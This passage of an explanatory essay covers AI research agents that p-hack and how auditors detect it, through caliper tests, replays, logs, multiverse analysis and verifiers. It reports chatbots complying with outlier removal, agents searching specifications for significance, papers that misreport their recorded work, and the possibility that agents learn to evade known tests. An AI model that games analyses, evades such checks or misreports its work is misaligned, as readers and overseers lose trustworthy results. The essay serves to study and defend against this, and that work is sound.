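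A simple calculation shows why the research design matters. Suppose an agent runs 20 specifications where no effect exists and reports the one with the largest estimate in the wanted direction. If every pair of z-statistics has a correlation of ρ, the search raises the reported z-statistic by an average of

1.87 × √(1 − ρ),

where 1.87 is the average largest value among 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. In a randomised trial, control variables usually change the estimate very little. With a correlation of 0.95, the gain is about 0.4. In an observational study, different controls and comparison groups can give quite different answers, and with a correlation of 0.5 the gain is 1.3. The agent is looking for a large estimate in both cases and has no reason to stop at 1.96, so the distribution moves upwards without a step. An auditor might notice that observational papers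 report larger z-statistics than trials on similar questions, but a real difference in effects or sample sizes would look the same.

Refusals also depend on the model and the practice. In *生成AIは研究不正をどこまで拒否するのか* [To what extent does generative AI refuse research misconduct?], Kawahara and Iwase (2026) asked three chatbots to remove outliers after a disappointing result. Claude consistently refused, while ChatGPT complied 30 percent of the time and Gemini more than 80 percent. Even a 70 percent refusal rate is weak protection against a persistent user, who would have a 66 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts if the attempts were independent.

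All three chatbots carried out at least 75 percent of the requests for optional stopping, in which a researcher keeps adding data until the result is significant. This practice produced a left-skewed p-curve in simulations when no effect existed, so it is one of the easier ones to detect. An agent working with public data cannot recruit more participants, but it could add years or states one at a time and stop when *p* fell below 0.05, which would have a similar effect.

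Companies have seen related behaviour in ordinary use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* describes an agent that helps staff compare versions of a product. In several sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing data from days with unfavourable results.

Removing a day to make a result significant leaves a clear pattern that caliper tests look for. In a 14-day experiment with equally informative days, the worst day typically falls 1.7 daily standard deviations below the average, and removing it raises a z-statistic of 1.6 to about 2.0. Results between roughly 1.54 and 1.96 would typically become significant this way, with new values between 1.96 and 2.36. An analyst who removes a day only when this makes the result significant will therefore leave a gap below the threshold and a pile-up above it.

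### From behaviour to trace

The next table compares the main behaviours under the same assumptions. No real effects exist in any row, every individual test is valid unless noted otherwise, and the searches use 20 independent tests.

| What the agents do | Significant results | Significant share within 0.1 of 1.96 | Significant results with *p* below 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report one planned analysis, with or without a misleading conclusion | 5% | 45% | 50% |
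| Vary what they measure, adding variation as large as the standard error | 17% | 48% | 68% |
| Share a bias that centres every z-statistic on 1.96 | 50% | 50% | 78% |
| Run all 20 tests and report the smallest p-value | 64% | 51% | 62% |
| Stop at the first significant result, or report the first test if all 20 fail | 64% | 97% | 50% |

The last two rows have the same false-positive rate. A caliper test would almost certainly detect the p-hacking in the last row with a few dozen results near the threshold, but would have almost no chance of detecting it in the row above. The p-curve is little help with either, because it is flat in the last row and right-skewed in the row above.

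It is harder to tell which of these two rules real agents follow. Gunsilius and colleagues also gave agents the data from a classic study of fast-food restaurants and the minimum wage, and asked for the most statistically compelling finding that a difference-in-differences design could justify. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same specification. This shows that GPT-6.1-Sol's choice depended on the results, but not which rule it followed, since either could produce that pattern. Only one of the rules makes results pile up at the significance threshold.

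These results are consistent with the corrected audit of APE, which found almost no bunching once Cunningham removed the rounding artefact. Digital Humanities Now describes the 651 papers in that audit as fully automated, with no human guidance, so no user was asking those agents for a particular answer. APE also instructs its tournament judge to give credit for credible null results. In the experiments, agents that were not pushed toward a result mostly behaved well too. Claude Code found support for the immigration hypothesis in only 2 of 20 neutral runs, and in the first minimum-wage wave even the agents that had read about job losses reported insignificant estimates 46 times out of 49.

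One weakness of the comparison is that a mild request produced false positives in 54 to 98 percent of datasets, and a system that writes papers might imply a similar request by asking for an interesting contribution. If APE's agents had responded as Luna did, nearly every paper would report a significant main result. Counting the papers with null main results would therefore test this possibility better than looking for bunching.

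The audit could also have missed a search that took place. Suppose 651 papers studied policies with no effect, and a tenth of the agents followed the rule in the last row of the table. About 15 headline results would fall within 0.1 above the threshold and 8 within 0.1 below it. Chance alone would put at least 15 of those 23 above the threshold about 10 percent of the time. If the same agents instead reported the smallest of 20 p-values, the expected counts would be about 12 above and 13 below, and a caliper test would not detect the search even in a far larger collection.

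## Could agents learn to pass the tests?

An agent that reports the smallest of many p-values can pass a caliper test without knowing about the test. Agents might also start passing because developers keep the systems whose papers appear free of p-hacking, or because an agent knows the test and chooses which results to report so that it passes. The evidence is much stronger for some of these possibilities than for others. All of them depend on a limit that applies to any test of published results, whether people or agents wrote the papers.

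### What a larger sample cannot fix

Each test's null hypothesis allows a set of distributions, and the test rejects only when the results are too far from all of them. If selection produces a distribution inside that set, collecting more papers does not help the test detect the selection, because it only makes the estimate of that distribution more precise.

Suppose a policy has no effect and an agent wants a positive estimate. It runs one analysis and reports the estimate if it is positive. Otherwise, it runs a second, independent analysis and reports that estimate, whatever its sign. Three-quarters of the reported estimates are then positive, instead of half, and the share that are significantly positive rises from 2.5 to 3.75 percent. But when there is no effect, the size of a z-statistic is unrelated to its sign, so the two-sided p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they would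 be without selection. A test that ignores signs could not detect this selection, however many papers it covered. Counting the signs would reveal an imbalance, but a real positive effect would produce one too.

One test can detect p-hacking that another misses because their null hypotheses allow different sets of p-curves. The combined test by Elliott and colleagues allows fewer p-curves than a slope test, so it can reject more of them. Some of the restrictions they check don't hold outside ordinary two-sided tests. If researchers test only for positive effects and many true effects are negative, the p-curve can rise even though nobody has p-hacked. The upper bounds still hold, but an auditor who allows for one-sided tests must accept more p-curve shapes as consistent with no p-hacking.

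Even the best possible test of p-values would have to accept every distribution that some mixture of honest studies could produce, because an auditor who doesn't know the true effects cannot rule out that mixture. Outside information, such as replications with new data, could rule out some mixtures.

### Passing by accident

The strongest evidence is for agents passing the tests without trying to. In Elliott and colleagues' simulations, reporting the smallest of a few p-values was nearly undetectable, and in several experiments, agents chose results in ways that leave no pile-up of test statistics at 1.96.

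In the vitamin D experiment by Fa and Culjak, for example, the two agents with opposite goals reported p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855. A caliper test would exclude both results because they are far from 0.05. A p-curve analysis would count the first as strong evidence of a real effect and exclude the second. The experiment used one dataset and one reported result per agent, so it shows that both tests can miss results like these, but not how often they do.

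### Passing because someone kept the system

A developer can favour undetectable p-hacking without intending to. Suppose a platform tries three systems on questions where no effects exist, and each writes the same number of papers. The first system reports a single planned analysis. The second runs up to 20 independent tests and stops at the first significant result. The third runs all 20 and reports the smallest p-value. An audit for bunching leads the developer to drop the second system, but it cannot distinguish the third from the honest first. If users then keep only papers with significant findings, the third system supplies 64 of every 69 papers they keep, or 93 percent.

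Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, objects more generally to this use of automated checks. She accepts that checks for reproducibility, robustness or preregistration can help human reviewers. But she argues that they are credibility proxies whose theoretical basis is still contested or incomplete, and that treating them as sufficient grounds for filtering papers harms science. A bunching test is also such a proxy, so using it to decide which platforms to examine more closely does less harm than requiring platforms to pass it.

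Bertran and colleagues came closest to measuring such a filter with their AI auditor, which rejected strongly prompted runs more often than neutral ones. An experiment on this kind of selection would also have to build new agents from the ones that passed and filter again, which they did not do.

### Avoiding a known test

The papers that describe these tests are public, so a language model may well have been trained on them. To evade a test deliberately, an agent would also need a reason to pass and would have to choose its results with the test in mind. None of the experiments on research agents described so far examined this directly, so the possibility, like selection by developers, still rests on an argument about incentives.

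An agent that saw only the test results would also find it hard to learn how to avoid detection. The tests evaluate whole collections of papers, while an agent usually writes one paper at a time with no memory of the others. A single pass or fail for 1,000 papers gives almost no information about which choice in which paper affected the result. Learning would be easier if every copy of the agent shared the same instruction or habit.

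*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) offers indirect evidence on how agents respond to a stated standard. Three commercial agents analysed 110 samples in which returns were unpredictable and 80 in which a real relationship explained 1 percent of the variation in returns. One sentence in the instructions named a 5 percent threshold and acknowledged selection, but left the agents to decide how to account for the specifications they had tried. With that sentence included, no agent's false-positive rate was significantly above 5 percent.

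Three agents met the standard legitimately, but two of them missed many real relationships. Those two, Sol and Terra, detected 6 and 15 percent of the real relationships, while a conventional test used as a rough benchmark detected about 25 percent. The third, Opus, detected 45 percent, against 39 percent for its own benchmark. The experiment shows that a stated standard can affect what agents report. Deliberately evading p-hacking tests would require this, but the experiment contains no example of such evasion.

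### A pipeline that sends rejected work back

*OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes a question, another runs the analysis, and a third writes the paper. Ordinary code checks the output of each of the first two agents before that agent can finish. If the output fails, the code adds the reason to the agent's conversation, and the agent continues until it passes or runs out of steps. Across 36 runs on different datasets, the code rejected 115 attempts to finish, and only four runs passed both stages without a rejection.

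About two-thirds of the rejections at the analysis stage (60 of 87) concerned the selection of results. These 60 make up 52 percent of the rejections across both stages. In 51 of them, the agent had kept a nonsignificant secondary analysis among the results for the paper. The other nine concerned the headline result, and some of those were probably for clerical errors, such as listing the result in the wrong place. Only one rejection was for an invented number, meaning one that did not appear in the output of the agent's code.

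Li and colleagues interpret the 51 cases as attempts to present weak results as findings. But their rule requires removing every nonsignificant analysis except the headline one from the manuscript, even those the agent honestly described as null results. The system keeps the removed analyses in the run's record, which holds 67 of them, compared with 265 analyses in the manuscripts.

The rule therefore prevents one kind of selective reporting by imposing another. Because the program removed the nonsignificant results, an auditor who applied a caliper test to the secondary results in these manuscripts would find almost none that just missed significance. The test could reject strongly even if no agent had p-hacked.

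The system can also return to the idea stage after a null result, up to twice. If no effects existed and each idea received one test at the 5 percent level, the chance of a significant finding would rise from 5 to 14 percent, unless the agent corrected for the earlier tests. The system accepts a null result as a valid conclusion, so a run does not have to use these extra attempts.

A better safeguard requires the agent to state how many tests it ran and correct its p-values for all of them, including those it removed from the paper, so dropping a failed analysis cannot make the remaining results look stronger. But the agent supplies the count, and the published conditions require it to cover only the analyses the agent has declared. The average run executed code about 32 times at this stage, so a test that the agent ran but never declared might go uncounted.

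The analysis stage eventually passed in 35 of the 36 runs. Specific feedback can evidently get an agent to correct a reporting fault during a run. It is less clear whether the agent became more careful or only met the stated condition. Many of the other rejections were for required fields left empty. A check for empty fields accepts a sound explanation, but it also accepts one that is merely plausible. Distinguishing correction from gaming would require comparing the accepted work against a standard the agent had not seen.

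### When another analysis costs almost nothing

Journals have long guarded against selective reporting by asking for robustness checks, which repeat the main analysis with different samples, controls or methods. In a working paper, the statistician Nic Fishman and the economist Gabriel Sekeres argue that making analyses easier to run undermines this defence. The figures here come from dyb's *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, an unsigned blog summary of their paper.

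In their model, a journal announces in advance what evidence it will accept. A researcher then runs correlated tests one at a time, paying a cost for each, and stops whenever she likes. She submits the results that most improve her chances of acceptance, and the journal cannot see the others.

Fishman and Sekeres estimated how much less time an analysis takes with a coding agent by timing one as it reproduced a paper's main analysis. The agent took 14 minutes, about 1/172 of the 40 hours taken by the fastest human reanalysis in a replication project. This is a rough estimate from a single trial, and a more conservative version gives 1/103.

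Fishman and Sekeres then fitted the model to specifications from about 100 published economics papers, which typically reported about 50 regressions each. If 50 favourable checks were enough before, a journal would now need about 6,994 to keep false discoveries at 5 percent of accepted findings. They use this number to argue that counting checks no longer works, not to recommend that journals ask for 7,000. A stricter significance threshold does not solve the problem either, because researchers respond by searching longer.

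A simpler model in Sekeres's *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* shows why. Suppose a journal requires five favourable checks, and each independent check has a 5 percent chance of favouring a false claim. A researcher who can run 20 checks will find five favourable ones for a false claim only 0.3 percent of the time. With 200 checks, she will succeed 97 percent of the time, and the table she submits will look the same as if she had run 20.

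*The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) works out what happens when the search has no limit. Suppose 10 percent of tested hypotheses are true and studies have 80 percent power. Without a search, 64 percent of significant findings are true. If researchers keep trying new specifications until one is significant and never publish a null result, every hypothesis eventually produces a significant finding. Only 10 percent of those findings are true, so a significant result gives readers no evidence that the hypothesis is true.

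Publishing some null results prevents this complete collapse. In Pollanen's model, a researcher who gets a null result either publishes it or tries another specification. If researchers publish half of the null results they reach, 51 percent of significant findings are true, no matter how many specifications are available. If they publish one in ten, the figure is 24 percent. Pollanen thinks most real fields are in this intermediate range. Cheap agents could push a field towards the lower end of that range by making it easier to try another specification than to write up a null result.

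Pollanen's result applies only when readers learn nothing beyond whether a finding is significant. Exact p-values and estimates contain more information, so the result does not make p-curve analysis or z-curve useless.

### What auditors can keep hidden

An agent that passes one test may fail another. If it always reports the smallest of 200 null p-values, for example, it will usually pass a caliper test but exceed the upper bounds on the p-curve. Referees may also doubt an implausibly large effect, and someone may rerun the code, so passing all of these checks is harder than passing a caliper test. But extra tests also produce more false alarms. Together, five independent tests at the 5 percent level would flag 23 percent of honest collections, and correcting for this makes each test less powerful.

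Auditors can use agents too. According to *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), it is now trivial to have a coding agent replicate a paper's analysis and add any variations a reader wants. Automated checks could also catch results that do not reproduce, at least where the data are public.

But human attention may remain scarce. In the model in *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an editor reserves the most valuable scrutiny for papers of wider scope, which weaker researchers find too hard to imitate. When drafting takes less effort, imitation becomes easier, but the number of reviewers stays the same.

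Sekeres proposes that editors choose the checks at random after the author submits the paper. Suppose a claim starts with a 10 percent chance of being true, and a check gives a favourable result for 80 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones. One favourable random check raises the chance to 64 percent, and a second, independent one raises it to 97 percent. These probabilities do not depend on how many analyses the author ran, because the author did not choose which ones the editor would see.

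Random checks fail if the author can choose the list of reasonable analyses after seeing the results. They also cannot stop an author from searching across hypotheses. If a false claim has a 1 percent chance of passing, an author who examines 100 independent ones has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that passes. Sekeres regards this as the main unsolved problem, and it applies to agents that choose their own research questions.

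Keeping the data hidden has better experimental support. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models analysed experiments from which the researchers had removed any treatment effect. Each model spent ten rounds looking for a better way to adjust the estimate and saw the p-value after every attempt. When the models could see all the data, they reported a false positive in 9.6 to 12.5 percent of experiments, about the rate that two or three independent tests would produce.

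The researchers also made each model commit to its next analysis before seeing the next batch of data. The false-positive rate was then 5.4 to 7.9 percent, about the same as for each model's first attempt. When the researchers reran the same analyses on the complete data and reported the most significant one, the rate returned to 8.8 to 12.1 percent. The protection therefore came from committing to each analysis before seeing the new data, not from choosing better analyses. It does not depend on the search leaving a pile-up of p-values.

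*Conformal Kelly* (2026) applies the same principle to an investment method. An agent scored about 200 configurations on 1,511 days of data, but its results file has only 47 rows because many trials were informal. The paper discloses this search and describes such a search as "only as credible as the evaluation it cannot see". It recommends adding a small preregistered test on sealed data. A sealed test remains valid even when the record of the search is incomplete.

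Shin likewise evaluated an agent's forecasting methods on held-out data after the search had ended. Holding out data is harder on a platform like APE, whose agents work with public data that they can examine before choosing an analysis. A more secure test would fix the agent's specification before the relevant data, such as next year's employment figures, are released.

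## Auditing the analysis instead of the paper: reruns, logs and alternative specifications

Sealed data protect an analysis only if someone seals them before the agent starts. For papers that already exist, an auditor needs other evidence, some of which is available for AI agents but rarely was for human authors in economics. The auditor can rerun the agent, read the log of its commands, or have other agents run the analyses it left out. These methods can provide evidence about a single paper, whereas a test of the distribution of p-values needs many papers.

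### Replaying the agent

A search makes a p-value misleading because the analyst would have reported something else if the data had come out differently. Nobody can observe what a human author would have done with other data. Gunsilius and colleagues observe it for an agent by restarting it on other versions of the data. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports a result, and the auditor saves its code.
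2. The auditor draws many smaller random samples from the data and runs the saved code on each one.
3. The auditor sorts the samples into favourable ones, where the code gives a p-value at least as small as the original, and unfavourable ones, where the p-value is larger.
4. On each sample, a fresh copy of the agent starts from the original prompt, does its own analysis and states which model and null hypothesis it chose. It then reads a description of the original analysis and decides whether the two match.
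5. The auditor compares how often the copies chose the original analysis on favourable and on unfavourable samples.

If *a* is the share of matches on favourable samples, *b* is the share on unfavourable ones, and *p* is the original p-value, then

corrected *p* = (*p* × *a*) / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*).

When the null hypothesis is true, a favourable sample comes up with probability *p*. The numerator is therefore the probability that the sample is favourable and the agent chooses the analysis, and the denominator is the total probability that the agent chooses it. If the agent is equally likely to choose the analysis whether or not the sample is favourable, *a* equals *b* and the p-value stays the same. If the agent chooses it only when the sample is favourable, *b* is zero and the corrected p-value is 1.

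Gunsilius and colleagues applied this to the fast-food data. GPT-6-Luna reported that the minimum wage increase had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.0252. Its copies chose the same analysis on 12.6 percent of favourable samples and 7.2 percent of unfavourable ones, so the corrected p-value is 0.043. Its upper confidence limit, which allows for the limited number of replays, is 0.052. The result is no longer clearly significant, but the correction is much smaller than would be expected for an agent that reports its smallest p-value.

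The samples must look like ordinary data to the agent. Drawing with replacement would duplicate some restaurants, and the agent might notice. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample size in the codebook did not match the data and spent part of the analysis trying to explain the difference, so Gunsilius and colleagues changed the numbers in the codebook too.

### What replay assumes

Replay works only if the prompt was fixed before anyone saw results, because nobody can replay a researcher's decision to change the instructions after seeing an estimate. The original p-value must also be one that would be valid if the analysis had been chosen in advance, so replay does not fix a regression that omits an important variable.

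Gunsilius and colleagues also make an assumption they call "Trust your agent", that the agent reports its analysis truthfully and recognises a match. For the minimum-wage data, they relaxed it slightly by having a stronger model, GPT-6.1-Sol, review the matches.

The agent must also choose the original analysis often enough for the auditor to count matches. With a vague prompt, it may never return to the same question. APE's agents propose their own questions, so an auditor would probably have to fix the question and replay only the later choices, which would miss any selection among questions.

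Finally, the agent must respond to results in the smaller samples much as it did in the full data. A z-statistic of 2 shrinks to about 0.6 on average in a sample one-tenth the size. This usefully removes most traces of the original result, but it can also remove another pattern that influenced the agent's choice, and more replays would not restore that pattern.

The auditor must sample independent units, so this doesn't work for a single time series. If a policy varies by state, the auditor has to draw whole states, and a tenth of the 50 US states is only five. With data from 46 countries, Gunsilius and colleagues used samples of 16.

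### How well replay works

Gunsilius and colleagues first tested the method on a simple program whose selection rule they knew. The program picked the smallest of six null p-values 80 percent of the time and a random one otherwise, which gives a false-positive rate of about 22 percent. With 100 replays on each kind of sample, the correction lowered the rate to 4.2 percent and agreed with the exact answer in 98 percent of datasets.

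They then tested real agents. The table shows how often GPT-6-Luna and the replay test reported significance at the 5 percent level.

| Data | Agent's own p-value | Replay test | Replays per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated programme, no effects | 98.0% | 5.1% | 640 |
| Three published experiments, no real treatment effect | 97.1% | 5.9% | 240 |
| Simulated programme, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 240 |
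| Simulated programme, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 240 |

The correction removes nearly all the excess false positives but loses some power. A test of employment chosen in advance would have detected the smaller effect 78.8 percent of the time and the larger one 99.0 percent. Part of the gap comes from the agent's choice of analysis. On new data with the smaller effect, its chosen analyses were significant only 67.9 percent of the time.

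In the simulated data with no effects, Luna returned to its original analysis on 10.1 percent of favourable samples but only 0.31 percent of unfavourable ones, which shows how strongly it selected. In 19 of 99 datasets, no replay matched, so the method gave no estimate and counted the result as not significant. These cases account for some of the low false-positive rate.

Replays also produce many results from one agent on one question, which collections of finished papers rarely provide. In the 3,000 minimum-wage replays, the reported p-values bunched clearly just below 0.05, mostly because the agent departed from the original specification. The prompt required difference-in-differences, so the agent could vary little beyond details such as the employment measure and the control variables. That kind of search is slow, and a caliper test might have detected it. But the prompt also asked for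 the most statistically compelling finding, so this bunching does not show that APE's agents searched the same way.

Replays mainly take agent time. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as to run the code for it. At 240 replays per paper, auditing 1,000 papers would take 240,000 agent runs. Auditing a random sample of 50 would take 12,000. If the method always detected selection and found none in the 50, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 6 percent of the platform's papers involved it. If the method detected selection only half the time, that limit would be about 12 percent. By comparison, a caliper test with more than 600 results near the threshold has little chance of detecting p-hacking when a tenth of authors do it.

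### Can the agent correct its own p-values?

Having the agent count its tests and adjust for them would take less compute than replay. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol did this without being asked. It counted 26 specifications, and its correction raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while replay raised it only to 0.053. Most of the 26 were close variants, so a correction that treats them as independent tests is too severe.

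Sol's count also depended on what it found. In replays on smaller samples, its count ranged from 6 to 194 tests. A valid correction has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported on another dataset, including those it never ran on this one.

In simulations with no real effects, all four agents made some corrections, but none ever returned a corrected p-value as the headline number. The opening of the report gave the corrected value for between 7 and 25 percent of their significant findings.

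### What logs add to the paper

Using a log of the original run takes far fewer resources than doing hundreds of new runs. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested how much logs help. They gave two research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the task of classifying sequences of symbols. The task was invented, so the underlying models could not have seen it in training.

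Both systems run several machine-learning experiments and use an internal score to decide which to report. Luo and colleagues found that this score could use results on the test data, which should stay unused until the end. It favoured experiments that did well on the test data, even when their results on the other data were weak. This resembles p-hacking because the reported result is the best of several. The paper that the system writes presents only one experiment, so a reader cannot see the others.

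Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether a run had a methodological fault. It was right 51 percent of the time when given only the paper and 74 percent when also given the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites newer figures from Luo and colleagues of 53.7 and 81.5 percent. Half the cases behind the newer figures had a fault, so guessing would be right half the time, and the paper alone gave the model almost no help. These rates combine selective reporting with three other faults, such as leaks of test data, so the rate for selective reporting alone could be higher or lower.

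An accuracy of 74 percent is too low to condemn an individual paper. If 10 percent of papers report selectively and the auditor correctly classifies 74 percent of both selective and honest papers, only 24 percent of the papers it flags will be selective. The auditor could still use its flags to choose which papers to replay.

Logs can also show how an agent searched. In the minimum-wage replays, 97.9 percent of Luna's runs tried an analysis interactively before writing any script, so the final scripts alone would leave out the start of nearly every search. Gunsilius and colleagues also reran the final regressions with other measures of employment. Luna chose each measure at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result as when it didn't, though it often kept its default even when another measure would have given a more significant result.

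An agent's explanation of its choices is weaker evidence than its commands. When Luna led with the clearest of its six immigration results, it described the extra regressions in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But in replays, it was 2.42 times as likely to choose that analysis when the p-value was at least as small as the one it reported. Some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so even a complete list of commands may not reveal why the agent stopped.

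### Papers that do not match their records

Some agents' papers describe the recorded work incorrectly. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested nine agents on 15 unsolved problems in computational science. Scientists, nearly all from American national laboratories, had proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good answer must meet. An AI judge compared each of the 135 resulting papers with its code and logs, and 114 failed at least one item on an integrity checklist.

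The most common defects were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85), and claims of work that the agent had not completed (68). The defect closest to p-hacking was the use of held-out data while developing a method, which the judge found in 23 papers. The figure of 114 is therefore not an estimate of how often agents p-hack, and it provides little evidence about APE because the papers are not about economics. Newer models did much better. GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed.

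These failures are usually less blatant than inventing data. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A program that only checks whether a number appears in the output would accept 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed numbers. It would also accept a p-hacked estimate, because the agent computed it.

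Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe InnovationEval, an evaluation in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, though their transcripts showed they knew about it. Detecting it requires a record of the runs the agents did not submit.

Deleting failed runs hides a search from the auditor, and losing the log of a successful run makes honest work look invented. Under the audit rules in *RIDAR* (2026), describing work that has no execution record counts as fabrication, while contradicting an existing record counts as misreporting. These rules are safe only if software outside the agent's control keeps the log. Lee and colleagues told their agents in advance which records to supply, but 128 of the 135 submissions still lacked adequate files or records.

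Strict automated checks also find discrepancies in human work. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to rerun the data and code behind 4,452 articles in five leading economics journals. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices (78 percent). The two studies' standards differ too much to compare this rate with the agents' 84 percent, but a high rate of flagged papers is not unique to AI authors.

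### Running the analyses the author left out

A paper can match its code exactly and still report only the specification that gave the desired result. A multiverse analysis tests whether the result depends on that specification by running every defensible combination of choices about the sample, controls, outcome and method. This used to be too laborious for routine use, but agents can now do most of the work.

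In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) audited ten papers that human researchers had published in a leading management journal. One agent listed the possible choices in each paper, and a second rejected invalid options and fixed the method for calculating significance before anyone saw an estimate. Gao and Xiao reproduced every paper's original estimates before a third agent ran the remaining combinations. A fourth agent reviewed the work.

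The conclusions kept their direction much more often than their statistical significance. The share of valid specifications that kept the published sign with a p-value below 0.05 ranged from 0 to 78 percent. It exceeded half in only two papers, and both of those had a second result with a much lower share. Five papers contained robustness claims that their own data did not support. Auditing each paper took hours of agent time and cost tens of dollars.

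The larger audit, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), used AI agents to estimate 62,409 specifications for 324 finance papers. The papers reuse 13 natural experiments, such as a change in the rules on short selling. For papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, an average of 68 percent of specifications kept the published sign, and 25 percent kept it with a p-value below 0.10. For 23 percent of the claims, no specification kept the sign with a p-value below 0.10.

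Some of this fragility comes from the audit. The agents found the original data or code for only 20 papers and had to rebuild the data for nearly all the rest. They reproduced 42 percent of the main estimates. For the claims they reproduced, an average of 41 percent of specifications supported the result, compared with 14 percent for the others. The overall average therefore probably understates how robust the published findings were.

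Gao and Xiao describe these analyses as inexpensive. They cite replication teams that spent an average of 13 active days reproducing an article and checking its robustness. If an APE paper cost about as much to audit as the management papers, auditing all 1,000 would cost tens of thousands of dollars. The agents would also start with the original data and code, which the finance audit usually lacked.

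A low survival rate does not show that an author p-hacked. Suppose an author runs one planned analysis and gets a z-statistic of 2.1, and other reasonable specifications typically move it up or down by 0.5. About 39 percent of those specifications will give a z-statistic below 1.96, even though the author selected nothing. A result with a z-statistic of 4 would survive nearly every such change, even if the author had searched across specifications to find it. In the finance audit, claims with larger published test statistics were more robust.

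The rank of the reported specification's p-value among the alternatives is more informative about selection. Suppose an auditor finds 20 equally plausible specifications for each of 100 papers. If the agents chose without regard to the results, about five papers should report the most significant of the 20. If 40 papers did, selection would be the likely explanation. This comparison can detect an agent that always reports its smallest p-value, which a caliper test misses. But specifications are seldom equally plausible, and a standard method may be both the most popular choice and the most precise, so it could often rank first without any selection on results.

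The finance audit found a related pattern, with support for claims falling as agents changed more of the analysis. The papers' own specifications supported 81 percent of reproduced claims when the agents used the audit's method for calculating significance. The share fell to 64 percent when the agents changed one choice and 47 percent when they changed three or more. Searching for significance would produce this decline, but so would journals publishing only the significant papers. Specifications further from the original may also be noisier or estimate a slightly different effect.

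### Automated verifiers

A verifier is an AI system that reads a paper, and often its code and data, to find errors. To measure how many errors verifiers miss, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott classified the errors a policy evaluation can contain and built a benchmark from that classification. In papers with a single known error, the best models of early 2025 found about 30 percent of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July 2026 OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent.

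The 99 percent is recall, the share of known errors that the verifier finds. An auditor also needs to know its precision, the share of reported errors that are real. If 10 percent of papers contained a certain error, and the verifier found 99 percent of those but also reported the error in 10 percent of the sound papers, only about 52 percent of its reports would be correct. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision by having an expert judge the findings of an older model, Codex 5.5, so their result does not describe the precision of the model that reached 99 percent recall.

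Recall also falls when a paper contains more than one error, as a weak paper probably does. The verifiers' confidence scores are not reliable enough for deciding which papers a human can skip. By September 2026, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had scanned all 1,000 APE papers and were still analysing the findings.

The 99 percent figure pools different types of error, so it isn't a detection rate for p-hacking. As an example of what a verifier should check, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott describe a paper that states its data source, regression method and p-value. All three statements could be true of a p-hacked paper. A verifier can notice that the code tests ten outcomes and the paper reports one, but if the agent deleted the other nine from its code, the verifier would need the log to find them.

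### Time-stamped plans

If the agent files a plan before the analysis, as APE's agents do, an auditor can spot a switched outcome without a log. A useful plan fixes the sample, outcome, method and main test, and specifies what the agent will do if, for example, too few states have data.

The auditor needs to check the plan's time stamp as carefully as its contents. Git normally takes the date of a saved version from the computer that saves it, so someone who controls that computer can backdate a plan. An independent registry that records when it received the file is safer. Even if the date is correct, the auditor needs a record of data access to rule out that the agent explored the data before writing the plan.

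An operator could also exploit repeated runs of an agent by filing a genuine plan for each of many questions and releasing only a paper with a significant result, which would match its plan. The auditor therefore needs a list of every plan, including those that led to no paper. APE's policy of releasing its failures helps with this.

An agent can also know something about the data before it opens the file. In the replay experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the original minimum-wage study in 18.7 percent of its logs. An agent that remembers which specification gave a significant result in a famous dataset could put that specification in its plan. Even though the agent wrote the plan before its own analysis, the plan would then rely on someone else's earlier search through specifications. This risk remains hypothetical, because Sonnet showed no sign of selecting on significance in this experiment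 and disguising the data made almost no difference.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods need different evidence, and most of them judge something smaller than a literature.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it judges | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution tests | Many independent results, sometimes thousands | A collection of papers | Searches that report the smallest p-value; publication bias; rounding |
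| Replay | The same model, prompt and tools; the data; hundreds of runs | One reported result | Analyses the agent rarely repeats; human changes to the prompt; inaccurate reports by the agent |
| Log audit | A complete record of commands and results | One run | Missing runs; false alarms |
| Multiverse analysis | Data that match the original, and preferably the code | One claim | Honest but fragile results; choices missing from the list; a bias shared by every specification |
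| Verifier | The paper, preferably with code and data | Errors in one paper | Several errors at once; false alarms; searches that left no trace |
| Time-stamped plan | An independent date and a list of all plans | The match between plan and paper | Vague plans; earlier access to the data or results |

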